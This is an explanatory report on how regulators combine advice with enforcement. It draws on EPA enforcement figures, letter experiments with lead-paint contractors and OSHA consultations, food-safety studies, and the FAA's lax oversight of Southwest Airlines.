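| New civil lawsuits | Environmental Integrity Project | January 2025 to January 2026 | 16, compared with 67 in Joe Biden's first year |
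| Administrative cases settled | Environmental Integrity Project | January to September 2025 | 1,648, compared with 1,218 under Biden |
| Toxic-substance inspections | EDGI | 2025 | 36% fewer than in 2024 |

The calendar partly explains this, because the EPA's fiscal year began in October 2024 and Biden was president for more than three months of it. *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* (2026), by EDGI members Stoll and Fredrickson, instead compares 21 January to 30 November in each year and finds that inspections for air, water and toxic substances all fell in 2025. But the EPA also reports concluding more than 2,300 civil cases in Trump's first year back in office, which the calendar doesn't explain.

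The EPA's headline figure counts cases it finished, whereas the lawsuit figure counts cases the government started. A large pollution case often takes more than a year, so a new administration spends much of its first year finishing its predecessor's cases. The Environmental Integrity Project found that 33 of the 40 civil lawsuits settled in Trump's first year back in office had begun under earlier administrations. Giles calculated that Biden's EPA was responsible for 99% of the civil penalties from court cases in fiscal 2025.

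The kind of case also matters, because the lawsuits that the Justice Department has to take to court usually concern more serious violations than the administrative cases the EPA can settle itself. The Environmental Integrity Project reported 35% more administrative settlements than in the same months under Biden. Nearly 40% of them concerned either plans for preventing chemical accidents or the rules for drinking-water systems. Half included a penalty, down from 59% under Biden.

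The choice of baseline also favours the EPA. Stoll and Fredrickson argue that enforcement has been weak since 2017, so a number can be the highest in nine years and still be low by older standards. The Environmental Integrity Project counted 2,000 administrative settlements in fiscal 2025, more than in 2017 or 2021 but fewer than the 2,251 in 2013. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Inside Climate News, September 2026) likewise accepts the EPA's figure of 2,127 cases as correct but calls it very misleading.

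Based on these figures, the EPA appears to be settling more small cases and bringing far fewer large ones. If fines also deter violations at plants that weren't fined, as Shimshack and Ward found, this change could also lead to more violations at sites the EPA has neither advised nor sued.

### Whether the policy has changed pollution

These figures cannot be used to judge the effect of the "compliance first" memo. The EPA's fiscal year ended two months before Pritzlaff sent the memo, and EDGI's comparison ended five days before. The figures for Trump's first full year back include only about six weeks under the policy. The fall in lawsuits therefore began before the memo, as did the rise in settlements that the EPA cites in its defence.

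The figures also measure the agency's actions, not firms' pollution. Jeffrey Hall, the EPA's head of enforcement, told Bloomberg Government in March 2026 that firms were fixing violations faster under the policy, but the article gives no supporting data and says it was too soon to measure results. As of early December 2026, no published data appear to link the policy to a change in violations or emissions.

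In January 2026, according to the Environmental Integrity Project, the EPA's database listed 697 facilities with serious air-pollution violations going back more than 34 months, and 3,001 that had been in significant breach of water-pollution law for at least three years. These figures provide a baseline for later comparison, since the backlogs should shrink if assistance speeds up compliance. However, the database can be slow to record that a firm has fixed a problem, and officials may miss some violations.

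More detailed records are also becoming available. In October 2026, three organisations launched a searchable collection of EPA inspection reports and violation notices, which Bergeson describes in *Eyes on Environmental Enforcement Provides Online Access to EPA Enforcement Records* (2026). Most date from 2021 to 2025, and some are from 2026. The records include measurements as well as judgments about compliance. For example, inspectors found methane above the legal limit at 677 locations across 12 large landfills.

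A researcher who used such records to judge the policy would face the same problem as Stafford, because inspectors find violations only where they look. If the EPA inspects fewer sites, or requires stronger grounds for a finding, recorded violations will fall even if firms pollute just as much. Emissions data collected without inspections would be a better test. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of more assistance from the effects of fewer lawsuits and tighter limits on remedies.

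## Letters, written guidance and help desks

Letters and brochures are the cheapest way to advise many firms at once. In two large American experiments, they led more firms to take one simple step, such as applying for a certificate or asking for a safety visit. But nearly all recipients did nothing, and neither experiment measured whether anyone was safer as a result.

### Where a letter can fail

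Written advice works only if the firm receives it, someone reads and understands it, and the firm acts on it. In an invented example, 90% of letters arrive, owners read half of those, 70% of the readers understand what they have to do, and 20% of those who understand do it. About 6% of firms change their behaviour (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2). Rewriting the letter so that every reader understood it would raise this only to 9%. An adviser who visits avoids much of this loss, because the owner is present and can ask about anything unclear.

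Some firms ignore even letters that could cost them money. OSHA issued roughly 24,000 citations with penalties in 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, and more than 20% of them went to debt collection because employers had not resolved them. In 2015 and 2016, researchers ran a randomised trial of a handout at the end of the inspection, a rewritten cover letter, a postcard and a reminder call. The department reports that in one phase these changes raised the employer response rate by 3.9 percentage points. These employers had all recently dealt with an inspector and faced a fine, so a leaflet about a rule that nobody has accused the firm of breaking probably gets less attention.

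### The EPA's lead-paint experiment

American contractors who disturb lead paint in homes, childcare centres or preschools built before 1978 need a certificate from the EPA. They apply online, declare that their employees have the right training, and promise to assign a certified renovator to each job. The form is not difficult, but only about 3% of the California contractors who probably needed a certificate had one. The EPA was unlikely to catch those without one, because it carried out only about 1,100 lead-paint inspections a year nationwide, enough to reach fewer than 0.5% of renovators.

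The EPA's regional office could not afford more inspections, so it worked with Short and colleagues to test the effect of sending letters. They selected 25,000 California contractors without a current certificate and divided them at random into five equal groups. One group received no letter. In January 2023, the EPA wrote to the other four groups on its letterhead, in English and Spanish.

The basic letter explained the rule, how to apply and where to get help. The other three letters added a few sentences to this text:

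- In the inspection warning, the EPA told contractors that it gave priority to inspecting uncertified firms and that many of those firms ended up paying penalties.
- In the moral appeal, it described how lead harms children and adults, and told contractors that the health of their community depended on them.
- In the business incentive, it pointed out that Home Depot, a chain of home-improvement stores, now hired only certified contractors to work on older housing.

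The table shows the share of each group that had become certified four months later. "Lapsed" contractors had held a certificate in the past.

| Letter | All contractors | Never certified | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Information only | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Information and inspection warning | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Information and moral appeal | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
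| Information and business incentive | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

The information letter produced 200 new certificates, compared with 11 in the group that received nothing. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it isn't clear that the information was responsible. The letter also mentioned possible penalties, and it came from the agency that could impose them. Short and colleagues included the penalties because earlier research suggested that advice can backfire without a threat behind it. The experiment therefore compares an understated mention of enforcement with a prominent one. To isolate the effect of advice, the researchers would have needed another letter that left out penalties, perhaps from a trade association.

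The prominent warning helped only with contractors who had never held a certificate. Of these, 127 got one after receiving the warning, compared with 85 after receiving the information letter, a statistically significant difference. Lapsed contractors responded about equally to both letters. For all contractors, the gap between 4.8% and 4.0% is less certain, since a simple test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.06.

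Short and colleagues suggest that some contractors had assumed the EPA was unaware of them, and that the warning corrected this. Lapsed contractors had dealt with the agency before, so they may have known that inspections were rare, or may have needed only a reminder. The warning did not discourage them either, which is some evidence against the worry, shared by Ayres and Braithwaite, that threats make willing firms less cooperative.

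### What a larger mailing might achieve

The experiment's overall percentages would not apply to a mailing to every uncertified contractor in California, because the researchers included all of the roughly 5,900 lapsed contractors. That group made up almost a quarter of the experiment but only 3% of the 185,000 uncertified contractors in the relevant trades. If each type of contractor responded as it did in the experiment, mailing the information letter to all 185,000 would produce about 4,500 certificates, a response rate of 2.5%. The inspection warning would produce about 6,500, or 3.5%, and roughly double the number of certified contractors in the state.

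The EPA's earlier campaigns targeted only lapsed contractors, presumably because they are the easiest to persuade. But even a 10% response from that group yields fewer than 600 certificates. A regulator that writes only to firms it already knows can get a high response rate and still miss most of the firms that break the rule.

Contractors might also learn to ignore the warning if they receive it every year and no inspector ever comes. The experiment lasted four months, and three-quarters of the new certificates came in the first month.

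### Arguments that made the letter less effective

Contractors whose letter mentioned Home Depot received the same instructions as those who received the basic letter, but fewer of them applied. The difference was statistically significant for both types of contractor. Some may have mistaken the letter for an advertisement. Contractors who lived near a Home Depot responded no better, so the offer of work does not seem to have interested many of them.

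The moral appeal also reduced the response rate among lapsed contractors from 10.0% to 7.6%. Short and colleagues wonder whether these contractors resented the suggestion that they were endangering children, since they had already learned to handle lead paint and lacked only a current certificate.

Tax authorities have had mixed results with similar appeals. In the experiments that Short and colleagues cite, officials reminded taxpayers that their taxes pay for schools, hospitals or police. Some of these letters increased payments, several had no effect, and after one, companies claimed larger deductions. Two experiments on property tax in Philadelphia, both led by the economist Michael Chirico, had different results. None of these letters helped people work out what they owed, so the results are evidence about persuasion, not about tax advice. But the mixed results are a reason to test an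 extra argument before adding it to a letter that already works.

### Certificates and lead exposure

In every group, more than 95% of contractors still had no certificate after four months. Some may not have needed one, because the researchers had to guess from licence types who worked on older buildings, and some lapsed contractors may have stopped doing that work. But this can't explain most of the non-response. Even if half the lapsed contractors no longer needed a certificate, only about 20% of the rest would have responded to the information letter.

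A certificate is also weak evidence of a safer home, since it shows only that a contractor filled in a form and made some promises. The rule requires the contractor to seal off the work area, clean up properly and check that the dust has gone, but the experiment did not measure whether contractors did this, or how much lead was in children's blood. A contractor who applied out of fear of an inspection might carry on sanding as before, while another might have read the letter and bought plastic sheeting but never applied.

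Contractors in wealthier counties were more likely to become certified, even though children in poorer households face a higher risk from lead. Wealthier customers may be more likely to ask for a certified contractor and to pay for the extra work. If so, letters to contractors may have the least effect in the neighbourhoods where the risk from lead is highest.

### Letters to workplaces with many injuries

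OSHA has also used letters to encourage firms to request its free on-site consultations. Juras, Honnef and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of the OSHA On-site Consultation Program (OSC)*, studied a letter that the agency sent in April 2011 to workplaces with high injury rates. OSHA had randomly chosen 840 of the 7,888 workplaces in their sample to receive no letter.

The consultation programme is meant for workplaces with fewer than 250 employees. Among these, 10.64% of those that received the letter requested a visit within a year, compared with 8.78% of those that did not receive it. This 21% increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.074), and the result was weaker still when larger workplaces were included (p = 0.11). The title of the U.S. Department of Labor's one-page summary, *Letters to Firms Increase their Requests for Free Workplace Health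 and Safety* (2015), therefore overstates the evidence.

In the letter, OSHA told employers that their workers were being injured more often than those at most other businesses, and that it might inspect up to 4,500 of the roughly 14,600 workplaces with the highest rates. It then recommended the consultation service, which it described as free, confidential and without fines. Near the end, it mentioned that it would publish a list of all the recipients.

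Some employers may have called a consultant because they learned from the letter that their injury rate was unusual or that the service existed. Others may have wanted to fix violations before an inspector found them, or to postpone the inspection, since OSHA defers routine inspections while a consultation is in progress. A few may have been embarrassed about the list. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the offer of help from that of the threat of inspection, because every letter contained both. OSHA also planned to inspect at least 840 of the workplaces that received the letter and none of those that didn't, so some of the difference could be due to the inspections themselves.

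Juras and colleagues think awareness is the more likely explanation. The letter seemed to work best at workplaces that had not been inspected for five years, where requests rose from 6.8% to 10.0%. Requests did not rise at recently inspected workplaces, whose managers should already have known about their hazards. If fear of an inspection had driven the requests, there should also have been a rush of them in the first two months, but there was no clear sign of one.

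This reasoning is plausible but far from conclusive. The researchers compared many subgroups without correcting for the number of comparisons, and managers who have not seen an inspector for years may also be the most alarmed by the prospect of an inspection. In the lead-paint experiment, firms with no previous contact with the regulator again responded most, but their letter contained an explicit warning. The EPA sent other contractors the same letter without the warning, so this experiment provides much better evidence that the threat made the difference.

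### Brochures without a warning to the firm

A much larger trial tested an offer of help without any warning about the firm's own record. In 2014, researchers mailed brochures about OSHA's consultation service to about 31,000 small and medium-sized workplaces in hazardous industries, once a month for three months, and compared them with about 66,000 that received none. *The Effect of Marketing on Demand for OSHA's On-site Consultation Program* (Juras, Minzner and colleagues) reports that 2.01% of the workplaces sent brochures requested a visit within six months, compared with 1.05% of the others. With a sample this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

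A regulator can therefore increase demand for advice without telling a firm that it may be inspected next. Most of the additional requests came while the brochures were still arriving. Requests did not fall below the comparison group's level afterwards, so the brochures seem to have produced new requests instead of bringing forward ones firms would have made anyway. About 85% of the additional requests came from workplaces that had not asked for a visit in the previous five years.

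Marketing specialists designed brochures that appealed to owners' desire to make their own decisions, their fears, or their interest in saving money through safety, but none did detectably better than OSHA's existing brochure. Follow-up emails added nothing either, although the researchers had addresses for only 56% of the workplaces that were supposed to get them.

Juras, Gorman and Klerman (2023), in *Using Behavioral Insights to Market a Workplace Safety Program*, suggest that the effect came from either the basic information or the friendly cover letter from a senior official sent with every brochure. If most owners read the letter and only glanced at the brochure, that would also explain why wording mattered little here but a lot in California, where the EPA put the different arguments in the letter itself.

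The brochures produced about one additional request for every 100 workplaces. Printing and postage cost $2.78 per workplace, or about $280 per additional request. That is cheap, but the effect on injuries across the whole group must be tiny. If each request led to a visit that reduced injuries by 10%, injuries across the 100 workplaces would fall by about 0.1%. No study of realistic size could detect this, so the case for the brochures depends on separate evidence about whether consultations work.

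### Small firms that wait to be told

Guidance on running a safe kitchen requires much more of owners than a letter about a certificate, which requires only one simple action, and there is good evidence that many owners don't follow the guidance. Yapp and Fairman (2006), in *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, studied catering businesses in England and Wales. They interviewed each owner, read the local authority's file on the business and inspected the premises themselves, so they did not have to rely on owners' accounts of their own compliance.

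One study found that 62% of food business owners lacked the knowledge they needed to comply. About 42% did not understand "hazard analysis", which British law required of them. It means finding the steps at which food could become unsafe, such as cooling cooked rice, and keeping them under control. Owners who don't understand the term can't act on a leaflet that tells them to review their hazard analysis, even if they read it.

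Lack of time was a barrier in about 54% of businesses. But Yapp and Fairman argue that owners failed to find out about the rules mainly because they did not see doing so as part of running a business, and expected the inspector to tell them what the law required. Food officers in Scotland similarly told Food Standards Scotland that small businesses rely on officers' visits for information because they don't have time to look for it or don't know where to look.

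An owner who depends on the inspector in this way may take silence as approval. One baker told Yapp and Fairman that an official had once asked for flyscreens on all the windows. The bakery had not fitted them by the next inspection, and nobody mentioned it. The baker concluded that they were optional, whatever the written guidance said. Short and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Fairman and Yapp (2005) among the evidence that firms comply better when regulators give them clear, consistent and practical information.

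Distrust was a problem as well as lack of knowledge, and 83% of the businesses deliberately ignored some requirements because they distrusted the inspectors and the rules. One pub owner saw no reason to replace cracked floor tiles, since nobody prepared food on the floor. Repeating the rule would not have changed this owner's mind, but explaining how dirt and bacteria collect in the cracks might have. A leaflet can explain this as well as a visitor can, if the owner reads it.

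In British research on small firms, IOSH, a professional body for safety specialists, reports that the lack of awareness described in earlier studies was "not really borne out", because owners regarded the law as an important reason to work safely. But the study was not designed to measure awareness, and an owner can take the law seriously and still misunderstand it. Some firms also appeared to have trouble getting guidance.

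A firm's view of the regulator may affect whether it looks for guidance. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE (2016), found that small firms due for inspection tended to see it as a threatening police force, while firms that knew it only through its website saw it as harmless but remote. Firms that feel threatened by the regulator have a reason to avoid its advice, and those that find it remote may not feel much need for advice.

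### Help desks

A help desk, such as the European AI Act Service Desk, lets people describe their own situation and ask again if they don't understand the answer. But they have to realize they have a question first. Yapp and Fairman found that a third of owners were unaware of food safety problems in their own kitchens until an inspector pointed them out, so those owners would have had no reason to call. A help desk is probably most useful to firms that already know a rule exists and are trying to follow it.

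There is much less evidence on whether help desks improve compliance than on whether letters do. A literature review for Safe Work Australia concluded that very little is known about how and why regulators' interventions influence compliance in general.

The figures a help desk can easily collect, such as the number of calls, waiting times and callers' satisfaction, do not show whether firms did anything differently. Satisfaction, for example, was a poor guide in the Norwegian trial. Comparing callers with other firms would not show this either, because firms choose whether to call.

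Callers' questions can help a regulator improve its guidance. If 300 out of 1,000 help desk callers ask whether a rule applies to them, the regulator knows to rewrite the paragraph explaining who the rule covers, and can then check whether those calls become less common. It is harder to find out whether the callers went on to comply, because the regulator would need to identify them and match their names to inspection records. Many firms would not call if they knew the regulator did this.

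## Keeping advice separate from enforcement

A firm may hide its problems from any adviser who can punish it, and a regulator may hesitate to penalize firms it is used to helping. OSHA deals with these problems by keeping its consultants' files away from its inspectors unless an employer fails to correct a serious hazard. The rule probably makes firms more willing to ask for help, but the evidence is mostly employers' statements about what they would do. There are also good arguments for letting inspectors give advice.

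Fear of inspectors may keep the firms that most need help from asking for it. Suppose a consultant's visit is worth $1,000 to a workshop owner and would uncover violations that could bring $10,000 in fines. If the owner thinks there is a 5% chance that the findings will reach an inspector, the expected cost of asking is $500, and the visit is still worthwhile. At 15%, the expected cost is $1,500, and the owner doesn't call. An owner with violations that could bring $40,000 in fines would stop calling at anything above 2.5%, unless the advice was also worth more.

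A promise of complete secrecy would remove this fear, but it could endanger workers. If a consultant found a crew digging in a trench that was about to collapse and the employer refused to stop, the consultant could not report the danger.

### What can go wrong

A regulator that gives advice also risks capture, meaning it comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Advisers spend much of their time with managers and may start to see problems as managers do.

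The regulator may also have to judge its own advice. If an adviser approved a machine guard last year and an inspector from the same office now finds it inadequate, the inspector has to tell the firm that a colleague was wrong, and some inspectors will prefer to say nothing.

Firms can use advice to protect themselves from enforcement. They can argue that an official told them they were complying, or arrange a consultation to keep inspectors away.

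Finally, the money for advice may come out of the inspection budget. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2004), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that OSHA raised the share of its budget for voluntary programmes from about 20% in 1996 to about 28% in 2003. The share left for everything else, including inspections, fell from about 80% to about 72%, so OSHA's total budget had to grow by about 11% to keep that spending level. These figures do not show that OSHA cut inspections.

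Separating advice from enforcement helps with only some of these risks. Firms can ask for help more easily, and inspectors can more easily disagree with the advice. But separation does not protect the inspection budget, and an industry can also capture advisers in a separate body.

### Three ways to organise advice

The most complete way to separate advice from enforcement is to put advisers and inspectors in different organisations. Ontario's industry associations and the Massachusetts Office of Technical Assistance worked this way. In the 29 American states where federal OSHA enforces the rules, the consultants work for the state and the inspectors work for the federal government. The drawback is that an adviser whose warnings are ignored has to persuade another organisation to act, and the two organisations may interpret the same rule differently.

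A regulator can instead put its advisers in a separate unit, as Washington State does. In 2001, OSHA created similar advisers, called compliance assistance specialists, to explain its standards and promote its voluntary programmes. According to GAO, most had been inspectors but took no part in enforcement as specialists. Advisers who used to be inspectors know what inspectors look for. But firms have to trust the agency to keep the two units apart, and they can't easily check that it does.

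Other regulators let the same inspector advise and punish, as in the Norwegian home-care inspections. The firm deals with one person who knows the site and can speak for the agency. But the firm has no protection if it reveals a problem, and the inspector is largely responsible for keeping help from turning into leniency.

### OSHA's rules on consultation

OSHA's consultation programme combines the first two designs, because the same federal regulation, 29 CFR Part 1908, applies whichever government employs the inspectors. The regulation's section *Relationship to enforcement* requires the consultation service to have its own managers. In states that run their own enforcement, those managers cannot also manage or schedule inspections.

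The service may not give OSHA a client's name or file for use in enforcement, with a few exceptions. Two concern employers who fail to remove a hazard. The others allow the service to tell inspectors when to postpone a visit or which firms have earned an exemption.

*Consultation Agreements* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) requires employers to immediately remove workers from any imminent danger a consultant finds. If an employer doesn't, the consultant must warn the workers and notify OSHA at once.

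For other serious hazards, the employer has until the agreed deadline to fix them. The consultation manager can extend the deadline if the employer has tried in good faith to meet it, was delayed by something outside the firm's control, and is protecting workers in the meantime. If the employer still doesn't fix the hazard, the manager must refer the case to the enforcement agency, which reviews the facts and decides whether to act.

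Gray and Mendeloff report only a handful of referrals a year, out of perhaps 20,000 visits. They think this is mostly because firms fix what consultants find. If employers believe the threat of referral, consultants will seldom need to carry it out. But consultants may also miss hazards on limited visits, and a manager who wants to keep a client's goodwill might grant an extension too easily. The low number of referrals is consistent with any of these explanations.

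OSHA also postpones routine inspections of the conditions that a consultation visit covers while the visit is "in progress". A visit is in progress from the opening meeting until the last deadline for correcting hazards, including any extensions. However, the consultant must stop if OSHA is about to investigate an imminent danger, a death, a catastrophe or a complaint.

This protection could last a long time if the deadlines are generous. When OSHA revised the regulation in 2000, one commenter suggested a 60-day limit. OSHA refused, saying that the state programmes were best placed to set reasonable deadlines.

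An employer cannot delay an OSHA inspection by requesting a consultation after the inspector has arrived. The consultation has to wait until the inspection is over and OSHA has decided not to issue a citation. If OSHA issues one, the consultant can help with the cited violations only after the citation becomes final.

### The dispute over consultants' reports

In 1999, OSHA tried to give its inspectors more access by proposing that states hand over a consultant's written report on request if it was relevant to an enforcement case. OSHA's *Consultation Agreements* (2000), which announced the final regulation, reports that many employers said they would not use the service without a guarantee of confidentiality, and several commenters feared the programme would eventually collapse. Others supported the proposal as a fair balance between employers' interests and workers' safety.

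OSHA had said it would ask for reports only in extremely rare cases, but it accepted that even the impression of routine access could deter employers from using the programme. Under the final rule, it can obtain a report from the state after a referral. It can also demand one from the employer if its own investigation gives it reason to believe that the employer left a serious hazard uncorrected, created the same hazard again or lied to the programme.

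The employers' warnings are some evidence that confidentiality matters, but they came from people who wanted OSHA to drop the proposal and who lost nothing by threatening to stop using a free service. Employers and states made similar objections to another proposal, which required firms to post a list of serious hazards for workers to see. Some states already required employers to post or share consultants' findings, and OSHA noted that this had not harmed their programmes. A worker who reads the list can still report the hazards to an inspector. OSHA kept the posting requirement but promised not to inspect a firm because of a complaint based on the list, as long as the employer met the deadlines and protected workers in the meantime.

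### Relying on official advice

A firm that follows a consultant's advice can still get a citation. Under the regulation, the advice doesn't bind an inspector, and a consultant's failure to notice a hazard is no defence.

In an earlier example, an adviser told a workshop owner that a $1,400 guard was adequate, when the owner had expected to pay $2,000. If an inspector later decides that the cheaper guard is inadequate, the owner has to buy the $2,000 guard too, spending $3,400 in total. A small firm that asked for help because it didn't understand the rule is unlikely to notice the adviser's mistake. If such cases became known, other owners would have less reason to ask for advice.

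There are still good reasons for the rule. A dangerous saw can injure someone whether or not a consultant approved it. And if a clean report protected a firm from citations, owners could steer the consultant away from their worst machines and then show the report to an inspector.

OSHA's compromise is to consider good faith when it sets the penalty. An employer doesn't have to tell an inspector about an earlier consultation, but if it shows the inspector the consultant's report, OSHA can take the report into account when deciding how much to inspect and fine. If the inspector finds a serious hazard that the consultant had already identified, the local OSHA director can impose the minimum penalty, as long as the employer is following the consultant's recommendations in good faith. The Massachusetts auto-body programme made a similar offer.

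If a firm makes an honest mistake because it trusted an official, it seems sensible to require the firm to remove the hazard but not to punish it heavily. A regulator could go further and waive the penalty entirely if its adviser misread the law, though it would have less reason to do so if the firm had left out an important fact.

The problem is harder when nobody has written the advice down. The baker who concluded that flyscreens were optional relied on an inspector's silence and could hardly have proved it. OSHA's consultants send the employer a written report that restates what the employer asked for and describes the conditions they examined, which should reduce disputes about what they approved.

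### Exemptions from routine inspections

OSHA rewards some firms for good safety management by exempting them from routine inspections. Small firms can earn this exemption through the Safety and Health Achievement Recognition Program (SHARP), which the consultation service runs. A consultant must examine the whole workplace, and the employer must correct every hazard, including minor ones, and run an effective safety programme.

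According to OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Onsite Consultation Agreements* (2025), the first exemption lasts up to two years and each renewal up to three. Firms that are close to qualifying can get up to 18 months. OSHA still inspects exempt sites after a death or formal complaint, or if workers are in imminent danger. The US Department of Labor (2025) reported that SHARP had about 1,000 members.

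The Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), which date from 1982, offer a similar exemption to workplaces of any size with exemplary safety systems and low injury rates. OSHA's own regional offices review the applicants and oversee the sites afterwards. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) found that the number of sites more than doubled, from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, and that OSHA was not making sure they all still qualified.

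GAO's most serious evidence came from 30 VPP sites where 32 workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's rules required its regional offices to review each site's safety system after a death and decide whether the site should stay in the programme. GAO found no record of these reviews in the VPP files. From interviews and inspection files, it learned that five sites had withdrawn, five were on conditional status for a year, and three were still awaiting the results of an investigation. The other 17 had stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review. One of these had had three separate fatal accidents, and another kept its place in the top tier after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death.

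Injury rates raised similar doubts. At 12% of sites, at least one three-year average injury rate was above the industry average. One site reported 10.0 injuries per 100 workers in an industry that averaged 2.4. Where GAO could compare the rates sites reported with those OSHA found on its visits, 35% did not match. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's injury targets to pressure workers not to report injuries.

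None of this means that VPP sites were unusually dangerous. GAO's count averages fewer than six deaths a year, and the sites employed more than 500,000 people throughout the period. At the national rate of about four deaths per 100,000 workers, they would have had about 20 a year. The comparison is rough, because the national figure includes many road accidents and GAO's list of deaths may have been incomplete. But GAO criticized OSHA for failing to remove sites that no longer met its standards, which can happen even if most members are safe.

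GAO blamed weak internal controls. It did not find that officials had protected the sites because they saw them as partners, though the officials did have a motive to protect them. OSHA's head office gave each region an annual target for approving new sites, and an office trying to recruit members has little reason to expel them. Volunteers from other VPP sites also carried out parts of the reviews, so companies helped judge each other.

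GAO did not know whether VPP reduced injuries, because nobody had compared its members with similar sites outside the programme. OSHA had commissioned a study from Gallup, but it did not settle the question because only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire and Gallup did not check the injury figures they gave. Five years earlier, when OSHA was planning to expand VPP from 1,000 sites to 8,000, GAO had found the voluntary programmes promising but had advised OSHA to evaluate them before expanding them.

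In August 2009, OSHA's acting head ordered changes in response to GAO's findings (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

### The FAA and Southwest Airlines

A more dangerous failure occurred at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, when an inspector helped an airline avoid a penalty. The FAA requires airlines to check older Boeing 737s regularly for cracks in the fuselage, a rule it introduced after a 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight in 1988.

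In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA inspector who oversaw its maintenance that it had missed these checks on 46 aircraft. The FAA's rules required the airline to ground the aircraft and the inspector to make sure that it did. Instead, according to *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (Scovel, 2008), the inspector encouraged Southwest to report the violation under a voluntary disclosure programme, which spares an airline any penalty if it has a comprehensive solution to the problem. Over the next eight days, the aircraft made 1,451 flights with an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest checked them, it found cracks in five.

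Scovel, the Transportation Department's inspector general, found several reasons for the failure. One inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case, and the manager of the office did not know how serious the violation was. The FAA had also accepted earlier disclosures without making sure that Southwest had fixed the underlying problem. The airline violated four safety directives a total of eight times between December 2006 and the spring of 2008. The Southwest manager who handled its disclosures had worked at the FAA under the same inspector and had changed employers in two weeks.

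The FAA's own reviews had found by April 2007 that the inspector was complicit, but the agency took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. It later proposed a fine of more than $10 million.

In 2003, the FAA launched a customer service initiative that defined its customers as the people and companies that requested its services. Scovel observed that the initiative was aimed at airlines, repair stations and other businesses, not passengers. He wrote that managers "appeared" to have fostered a culture in which airlines were the main customer, and that this seemed to have unintentionally harmed oversight. This interpretation is reasonable but less well established than the flights or the cracks.

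The Center for Public Integrity's *FAA inspectors cozy up to airlines* (2008) draws a broader conclusion, presenting the weak oversight as a symptom of close relations between the agency and the industry. Scovel found an "overly collaborative relationship" in the office that oversaw Southwest. He concluded only that the same gaps in management controls existed elsewhere in the FAA, so the agency could not be sure that the problem was unique to Southwest.

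The case is also weaker evidence against combining advice and enforcement than it may seem. The whistleblowers who exposed the violation were FAA inspectors too, so the agency's structure did not make everyone lenient. The FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for following safety directives since 1999, and a regulator with entirely separate advisers could have neglected that review just as easily. After one of the whistleblowers raised concerns, someone complained about him anonymously. The FAA took him off oversight duties for five months but never substantiated the complaint.

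Scovel recommended that a second official approve each disclosure. He also wanted the FAA to rotate its supervisors between airlines, and to bar inspectors who joined an airline they had overseen from representing that airline to the agency for a period such as two years. The FAA accepted most of his recommendations but rejected rotation.

In 2015, the FAA moved further towards advice by telling its staff to make more use of counselling, training and similar measures for firms that were willing and able to comply, as GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) describes. The agency promises in its *Compliance Program* statement to keep using penalties where necessary and not to tolerate intentional or reckless violations. GAO found that the FAA had not assessed whether the new policy made flying safer.

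Problems at the office overseeing Southwest also recurred. According to AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines*, the Transportation Department upheld further whistleblower complaints, including allegations that senior FAA leaders had interfered with the office between 2018 and 2020. That period began after the FAA changed its policy, but the complaints concern one airline and cannot show whether the change caused the problems.

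### The case for combining the roles

In 2008, the Transportation Secretary also appointed an independent panel to review the FAA, and the panel defended a close working relationship between inspectors and airlines. In *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation*, panel members Stimpson and McCabe (2008) argue that accidents have become so rare that further progress depends on spotting early warning signs. Often only the people directly involved know about these signs, and they may keep quiet if they expect a penalty. The panel therefore wanted to keep the voluntary disclosure programmes and their confidentiality.

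The panel also opposed compulsory rotation. It accepted that a long relationship could lead to capture, but thought detailed knowledge of one airline was too valuable to lose every few years. Instead, it recommended that experienced managers from elsewhere in the FAA review any office whose managers had been there more than three years. Stimpson and McCabe had ties to the aviation industry, which may have made them more sympathetic to this view, but the panel also included a Harvard professor of public management.

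One of the panel's proposals keeps advice and enforcement in the same office but separates them in time. Before the deadline for a new safety directive, while there was still time to make corrections, an airline could ask its local FAA office to check its progress. After the deadline, inspectors would have an unambiguous right to ground any aircraft that did not comply, without first proving that it was dangerous.

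A sudden swing from help to punishment can also be disruptive. In April 2008, days after Congress held hearings on Southwest, American Airlines grounded more than 300 aircraft because the FAA was about to take action over another safety directive. The airline cancelled 3,100 flights in four days. Some critics called the FAA too harsh, just after others had accused it of being too friendly. Earlier progress checks might have prevented the disruption by giving the airline a chance to correct the problem before the deadline.

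The safety directors and head nurses whom Braithwaite watched confided in inspectors who could punish their employers. They wanted the inspectors to order repairs, and a consultant without that power would have been less useful to them. An owner who would have to pay the fine has much more reason to keep quiet. Whether a firm hides its problems may therefore depend on whom the visitor talks to.

An inspector can also escalate faster by issuing an order during the same visit instead of making a referral. In Norway, inspectors who combined advice with orders improved compliance, while workshops without orders had no significant effect. This supports adding orders to advice but does not show that the same person should do both.

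### Advice from an insurer

Insurers have advised firms on safety since the early 20th century, long before OSHA existed, and they cannot issue citations. *The Impact of a State-Based Workers' Compensation Insurer's Risk Control Services*, by Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, examines visits by the Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation, a state-run insurer that covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. Its safety specialists, ergonomists and industrial hygienists visit firms at no extra charge, usually at the employer's request. Many private insurers use such visits to decide whom to insure and how much to charge. The Ohio bureau has no competitors for most of its customers and generally does not use visits this way, so employers have less reason to hide things from its advisers.

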